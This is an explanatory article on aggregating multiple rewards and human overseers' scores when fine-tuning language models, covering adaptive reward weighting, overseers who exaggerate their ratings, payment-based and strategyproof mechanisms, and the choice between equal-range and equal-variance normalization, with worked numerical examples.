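GDPO produced very short responses and lowered benchmark accuracy below the untrained model's. The two adaptive methods, SAW and SA-MRPO, avoided most or all of that loss by allowing longer responses. SA-MRPO's 2.5-point lead over SAW is uncertain because accuracy varied by about two points between training runs and each average covers only two or three runs.

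In separate tests on smaller or differently trained Qwen models, with one training run per setting, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. It also exceeded the length limit more often in 10 of the 15, though never in more than 1.7% of responses. On programming tasks, it passed more tests on three of four benchmarks, but its programs crashed more often on three of the four.

SA-MRPO requires the designer to supply the minimum and maximum of each reward and choose the exponent $\gamma$. The best exponent varied, with accuracy peaking at 0.5 for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, while the researchers chose 0.75 for the DeepSeek model. If an objective stalls at half its maximum because the policy cannot improve it further, SA-MRPO still gives it a large weight.

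Errors in the scores can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues set the length reward to zero for a fixed 30% of responses, chosen regardless of length. The average length reward then cannot rise much above 0.7, so at $\gamma = 0.75$ its weight cannot fall much below 0.41. Without the errors, an average of 0.97 would reduce the weight to 0.07. SA-MRPO still lost only 2.1 percentage points of correctness, compared with 2.3 for SAW and 5.9 for GDPO, although each figure comes from a single run.

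Lowering the weight of a mastered objective makes sense for length or format, but it could be dangerous for safety. If 99% of responses pass a safety check and half pass a correctness check, SAW gives safety a tenth of the weight of correctness, and SA-MRPO with $\gamma = 0.75$ gives it about a nineteenth. Wang and colleagues note that their method does not guarantee that the model keeps what it has learned. If the safety pass rate fell to 95%, SA-MRPO would raise the weight of safety only to about a sixth of that of correctness. A Lagrange multiplier with a limit of 1% unsafe responses would keep rising until the policy met the limit again.

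## Overseers who exaggerate, and whether equal influence is fair

An overseer who knows how a developer combines scores can adjust their own to gain influence. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) describes users who rate responses 0 or 10 to pull the average toward their real opinion. If nine ratings average 5 and a tenth user thinks 7 is right, an honest 7 moves the average to 5.2, but a 10 moves it to 5.5.

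### When both overseers exaggerate

Suppose overseers A and B score each of four responses from 0 to 10, and training produces the response with the highest total score. An overseer who exaggerates gives 10 to its favourite and 0 to the rest.

| Response | A's honest score | B's honest score | Total, both honest | Total, A exaggerates | Total, both exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
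| 2 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both are honest, the compromise wins and is worth 7 to each. If only A exaggerates, response 1 wins, which is worth 10 to A and 2 to B. If both exaggerate, responses 1 and 3 tie, and a coin toss between them is worth an average of 6 to each. Exaggerating is better for A whatever B does (10 instead of 7, or 6 instead of 2), and the same is true for B, but when both exaggerate, each gets an average of 6 instead of the 7 they would have got if both had been honest.

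If the scale had no upper limit, A could also multiply all its scores by 10. The totals would be 102, 77, 30 and 0, so response 1 would win. Separate normalization removes the effect of this kind of exaggeration because it cancels any uniform stretching.

Normalization fixes the spread of A's scores, but A still chooses how to distribute that spread among the responses. If A gives every response except its favourite the lowest score, its standardized scores are 1.73 for response 1 and −0.58 for the others. Adding B's honest standardized scores gives totals of 1.04, −0.01, 0.75 and −1.78, so response 1 still wins.

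The best way to exaggerate depends on which responses can win. If B's scores had twice the weight in the raw sum, response 1 would lose even if A gave every other response a 0. A would do better to give both response 1 and response 2 a 10, so that response 2, the compromise, would win instead of response 3.

Overseers can also inflate their influence by scoring more prompts. If A and B each score half the prompts and A starts scoring all of them, A's influence relative to B's doubles, even if each overseer's scores are normalized separately. A developer can prevent this by deciding in advance which prompts each overseer scores.

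An overseer can gain by misreporting even when each label records only a choice between two responses. In the earlier example of pooled labels, A supplied 60% of the labels and ranked the responses 1, 2, 3, but response 2 got the highest score. If A falsely ranks them 1, 3, 2, the Borda counts for responses 1, 2 and 3 become 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, so A's favourite, response 1, wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, suggests using voting rules that are harder to manipulate and collecting richer labels.

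### Charging overseers for their influence

In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a company that fine-tunes one model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a reward model. Training maximizes the groups' total reward, weighted by size, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

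The reported rewards cannot be negative, and they must either have a maximum of 1 or add up to 1 across all responses. A group therefore can't gain by stretching all its scores. But Sun and colleagues proved that a group can still gain by misreporting a lower score for its least favourite response, whatever the other groups report. This requires that the group likes some responses more than others and that its score for its least favourite is above zero to begin with.

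This follows from the formula for the optimal policy with a KL penalty, in which lowering one response's score reduces its probability and raises the probabilities of the others in proportion. If that response is the group's least favourite, the group's average reward must rise.

Suppose two groups of equal size judge two responses, each of which the original model gives half the time. Group A values the first at 1 and the second at 0.5, and group B values them the other way round. If both groups report honestly, the probabilities stay equal and each group gets an average value of 0.75. If A instead reports 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.25, the probability of A's preferred response rises to 88%. A's true average then increases to 0.94 and B's falls to 0.56.

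A group that already gives its least favourite response a zero can't use this tactic. Sun and colleagues derived a condition under which such a group would still gain from some other misreport. They argue that the condition usually holds, but they did not prove that it always does.

Their solution is to charge each group for the loss it causes the others. Let $W_{-A}(\theta)$ be the other groups' total reward from model $\theta$, minus the penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\theta$ is the model trained on everyone's reports and $\theta_{-A}$ is the model trained without A's report, A pays

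$$p_A = W_{-A}(\theta_{-A}) - W_{-A}(\theta).$$

In the example with four responses, ignoring the penalty, B would get its favourite if A did not take part. If A is honest, the compromise is chosen and B loses 3 points. At one dollar per point, A pays \$3 for a response worth \$7, a net benefit of \$4. If A exaggerates, B loses 8 points, so A pays \$8 for a response worth \$10, and its net benefit falls to \$2.

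A always does best by reporting honestly. The first term of the payment doesn't depend on A's report, so A's net benefit is a constant plus the total reward of all the groups, including A, minus the penalty. When A reports honestly, training maximizes that total minus the penalty. The payment also removes a group's incentive to overstate its size.

Calculating each payment requires a model trained without one of the groups, so ten groups would need ten extra training runs. The company could instead use checkpoints saved during the main run, but honesty would no longer be guaranteed to be each group's best strategy. Stopping the extra runs early would preserve that guarantee, but the company may sometimes have to pay a group instead of charging it.

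Sun and colleagues tested the idea with Llama 2 7B, using one pair of reward models for harmlessness and humour and another for the quality and faithfulness of summaries. They tried two ways of misreporting. A group could exaggerate its size, or it could report

$$\beta r_A + (1-\beta) r_B$$

with $\beta$ above 1 (a different $\beta$ from the one in the KL penalty). When the two groups are the same size and $\beta$ is 2, adding B's honest scores gives a total of $2r_A$, so B's influence disappears completely.

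Both tactics worked without payments, but with payments honesty was best in every case the researchers show. The groups were simulated, however, and for each report the researchers chose the best model from a small set of blends of models trained on one reward each, instead of running full training.

### What strategyproof training costs

Payments may be impractical when the overseers are annotators. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that is strategyproof without payments, meaning that no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

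In their model, each annotator compares a fixed set of response pairs and can label them according to false preferences. An annotator can exaggerate by being more consistent, because more consistent labels imply a larger gap between the two responses' scores.

The researchers assume that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as detail or politeness. In one example, annotator 1 cares only about the first feature and annotator 2 only about the second. Option $a$ has features (0.5, 0.5) and option $b$ has (0.75, 0). If both annotators are honest, $a$ wins with a total reward of 1 against 0.75. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as annotator 2 likes it, their weights on that feature cancel. Option $b$ then wins by 0.75 to 0.5, and annotator 2 gets a reward of 0.

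Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a single strategic annotator can destroy almost all the benefit of a recent method designed to maximize average reward. They also proved that with $k$ annotators and no restrictions on their preferences, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible average reward.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one voter is strategyproof because that voter has no reason to lie and nobody else's report matters. A rule that fully prevents manipulation can therefore give one overseer complete control.

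A fairer version picks the overseer at random. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule, called random dictatorship, as its main example of a strategyproof method. In the example with four responses, random dictatorship would choose response 1 or response 3 with equal probability. Each overseer would get an average of 6, the same as when both exaggerate and less than the 7 each would get from the compromise.

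Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case by adding an assumption. Their method estimates how much each annotator values each feature, then uses the median for each feature. Suppose five annotators value detail at −2, 0, 1, 3 and 4. The median is 1 and the average is 1.2. If the last annotator claims 400 instead of 4, the average jumps to 80.4 but the median stays at 1. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable values consistent with the labels.

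The added assumption is that a policy can change the average level of each feature independently of the others. This is often unrealistic, since more detailed answers are usually longer. Under this assumption and with perfect estimates, the best policy pushes each feature as far as possible in the direction given by the sign of its median value, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. If two annotators value a feature at +1 and a third values it at −10, the policy increases that feature even though the average value is about −2.7.

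The method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors leave some room for manipulation. The most an annotator can gain shrinks roughly with $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons per annotator, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. If everyone is honest, the loss compared with the best policy is at most on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

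where $d$ is the number of features. (This leaves out logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best policy.) The first term falls as the number of annotators grows, because the median approaches the average. That happens in a symmetric population, but not if two thirds of people mildly like a feature and one third strongly dislike it. The second term rises with the number of annotators, so doubling $k$ means that each of them needs four times as many comparisons to keep it the same.

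### Giving accurate overseers more weight

Hao and Duan take a different approach, adjusting each annotator's weight according to accuracy. In each round, annotators report the probability that one response is better than another. The developer later observes which response customers actually preferred and updates annotator $i$'s weight:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\big(1 - \alpha \times \text{average squared error}\big).$$

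This rewards honesty because an annotator who believes the probability is $q$ but reports $\hat p$ has an expected squared error of

$$q(1-q) + (\hat p - q)^2.$$

The error is smallest when $\hat p = q$. An annotator who believes the probability is 70% expects an error of 0.21 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%.

Hao and Duan measure regret, the extra squared error of the combined prediction compared with always following the best annotator. Average regret per round falls toward zero as rounds increase with their method, but not with a plain average or a median. In simulations with five annotators, where both the annotators' preferences and the correct answers were randomly generated, the method gave most of the weight to the more accurate annotators.

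Hao and Duan conclude that the median encourages dishonesty, which seems to contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues. The results differ because Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that annotators care about the trained policy, whereas Hao and Duan assume that they care about their own weight. Under a median rule, each annotator in Hao and Duan's setting therefore wants their own report to be chosen. If annotators care mainly about the policy, Hao and Duan's proof of honesty no longer applies, because an annotator might accept a lower weight later in exchange for changing an important result now.

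The method also needs a correct answer to compare with each report, which makes it better suited to predictions than to values. Suppose customers prefer one type of response 70% of the time, and an honest annotator with minority tastes reports 20%. With the step size Hao and Duan recommend for five annotators and 100 rounds, an annotator who reports 70% ends up with more than 20 times the minority annotator's weight. The majority's representative dominates by design, because the method counts the difference in taste as an error.

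### The case for equal ranges

Even if every overseer is honest, a developer still has to decide how much influence each one should have. Economists face the same problem when they add up people's preferences. They can measure how strongly someone prefers one option to another by offering them gambles. If a person is indifferent between response 2 and a gamble with a 70% chance of their favourite response and a 30% chance of their least favourite, response 2 lies 70% of the way up their scale from least favourite to favourite. But these choices don't show whether one person's whole scale matters more than another's.

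Relative utilitarianism sets each person's least favourite option to 0 and their favourite to 1, then adds the results across people. Dhillon and Mertens proved in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999) that it is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of the conditions in Arrow's theorem, which shows that an ideal voting system is impossible. Arrow required society's choice between two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens relaxed this so that the strength of people's preferences can count.

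Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation. They imagine a planner who prefers one lottery to another whenever everyone else does. They then ask how much the planner would reduce one person's chance of getting their favourite option, in favour of their least favourite, to make the opposite change for someone else. The rate must be one for one if the planner meets three conditions:

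- The rate between two people depends only on those two people's preferences.
- The rate doesn't change when people revise their opinions of redundant options, meaning options that everyone considers equivalent to some lottery over the others.
- The planner treats everyone alike.

The proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. Börgers and Choo present these conditions as describing how a planner might choose, not as a moral argument that the planner should choose that way.

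Under relative utilitarianism, people can still exaggerate by misreporting how they rate the options between their best and worst. Sobel (2001), in *Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism*, found that when people divide a set of goods under this rule and can misreport their preferences, they can end up with the same division as if each had received an equal budget and traded honestly in a market. Exaggeration therefore doesn't always lead to a bad result, although a single response can't be divided the way a set of goods can.

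### The case for equal spreads

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue for equalizing variance instead. They mainly discuss someone who is unsure which moral theory is correct, but say their arguments also apply to combining people's preferences. Their principle of equal say is that theories the person finds equally likely should have equal influence on decisions.

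Their first argument starts from a theory that gives every option the same score, which has no influence. The further a theory's scores are from being uniform, the more influence it has. For scores $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the squared distance to a uniform set of scores $(a, \dots, a)$ is

$$\sum_i (p_i - a)^2.$$

The distance is smallest when $a$ is the mean, where it equals $\sqrt{n}$ times the standard deviation. Giving every theory the same distance therefore means giving them all the same standard deviation. But if distance instead means the largest difference on any single option, the same argument supports equal ranges.

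The second argument uses voting power. Theories have equal say only if a slight increase in the decision-maker's confidence in one theory improves the expected result, by that theory's own standards, as much as the same increase would for any other theory. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proved that only variance normalization meets this condition. Counting only how often the extra confidence changes the decision, and not how much the change matters, would give a third rule, which equalizes the average difference between two options.

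They also object that equal ranges favour theories that sort options into two extreme groups. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1% confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. Saving a family is a tiny fraction of the utilitarian range, but lying uses the whole range of the other theory, so with equal ranges Sophie should tell the truth.

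### A choice on which the rules disagree

The same difference can occur between two overseers. In the table, A gives only 0 or 10, while B strongly prefers one response and sees little difference between the rest. The last two columns show the summed scores after rescaling each overseer's scores to run from 0 to 1, and after standardizing them.

| Response | A | B | Equal ranges | Equal spreads |
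|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | **1.20** |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | **1.2** | 0.85 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | −1.44 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | −1.73 |

Scaling both overseers' rewards to the same range favours response 2, because A prefers it to response 1 by A's whole range, while B prefers response 1 by only 80% of B's range. Response 1 is favoured if the rewards are scaled to the same standard deviation instead, because B's preference is 2.35 standard deviations and A's is 2.

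Removing responses 3 and 4, neither of which could have won under either rule, changes the result under equal spreads. Response 2 then wins by 1.42 to 1.13, because A now approves of only one response, which makes A's approval more unusual. The equal-range result doesn't change, since each overseer's best and worst responses are still there. When a policy often writes near-copies of the same response, standardizing within a group can therefore make an overseer's influence depend on how many copies happen to be in the group.

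Equal ranges are more sensitive to a single extreme response. If the group also contained a response that B scored at −90, B's preference for response 1 over response 2 would shrink from 80% of its range to 8%.

Neither rule stops overseers from exaggerating. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about research with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, notes that any way of putting preferences on a common scale can be exploited by lying, unless it lets one party decide everything or sometimes chooses an option that is worse for everyone.

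### Unequal stakes

The main objection to both rules is that they ignore how much is at stake for each party. Suppose overseer A cares only about whether a chatbot uses British spelling, while overseer B relies on the chatbot for advice about medicine doses. Equalizing their ranges or spreads gives A's spelling preference as much influence as B's need for safe doses. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider a similar objection about moral theories, which is that fairness applies to people, not theories, so a decision-maker should accept a theory's implication that little is at stake. They disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say reveals anything about how the theories really compare.

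One reply is that scores on separate scales usually contain no information about relative stakes, so equal influence is a way to decide without a common unit. This reply fails when such a unit exists, for example when records show how many people each kind of error injures.

Another reply is that counting stakes fully can give control to whoever claims the highest stakes. Suppose someone is 99.9999% confident in utilitarianism but gives a 0.0001% chance to a theory under which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving $10^{100}$ lives. If a life has the same value under both theories, the second will determine the choice in almost every case that involves a lie. The danger is greater with human overseers, because they can invent high stakes to gain influence.

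Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also recommend normalizing across all the decisions someone might face instead of one decision at a time. A theory can then have more influence on decisions that matter more according to that theory. They show that normalizing each decision separately can produce circular choices. Suppose three overseers rank three responses 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. When a developer compares two responses at a time, standardization gives each overseer an equal vote, so response 1 beats response 2, response 2 beats response 3, and response 3 beats response 1.

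*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) applies this broader kind of normalization to an agent that makes a series of decisions. It divides each theory's values by a measure of their spread across the situations the agent can expect to encounter. It also examines a system in which theories vote, and finds that strategic voting can make the system ignore stakes and miss compromises, as happened when A and B both exaggerated.

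Even this broader normalization gives A and B equal influence overall. If B's concerns matter more, the developer has to give B a larger weight after normalization, using evidence from outside the scores. The payments that Sun and colleagues propose could provide some of that evidence, since an overseer with more at stake should be willing to pay more, but the payments would also give richer overseers more influence.
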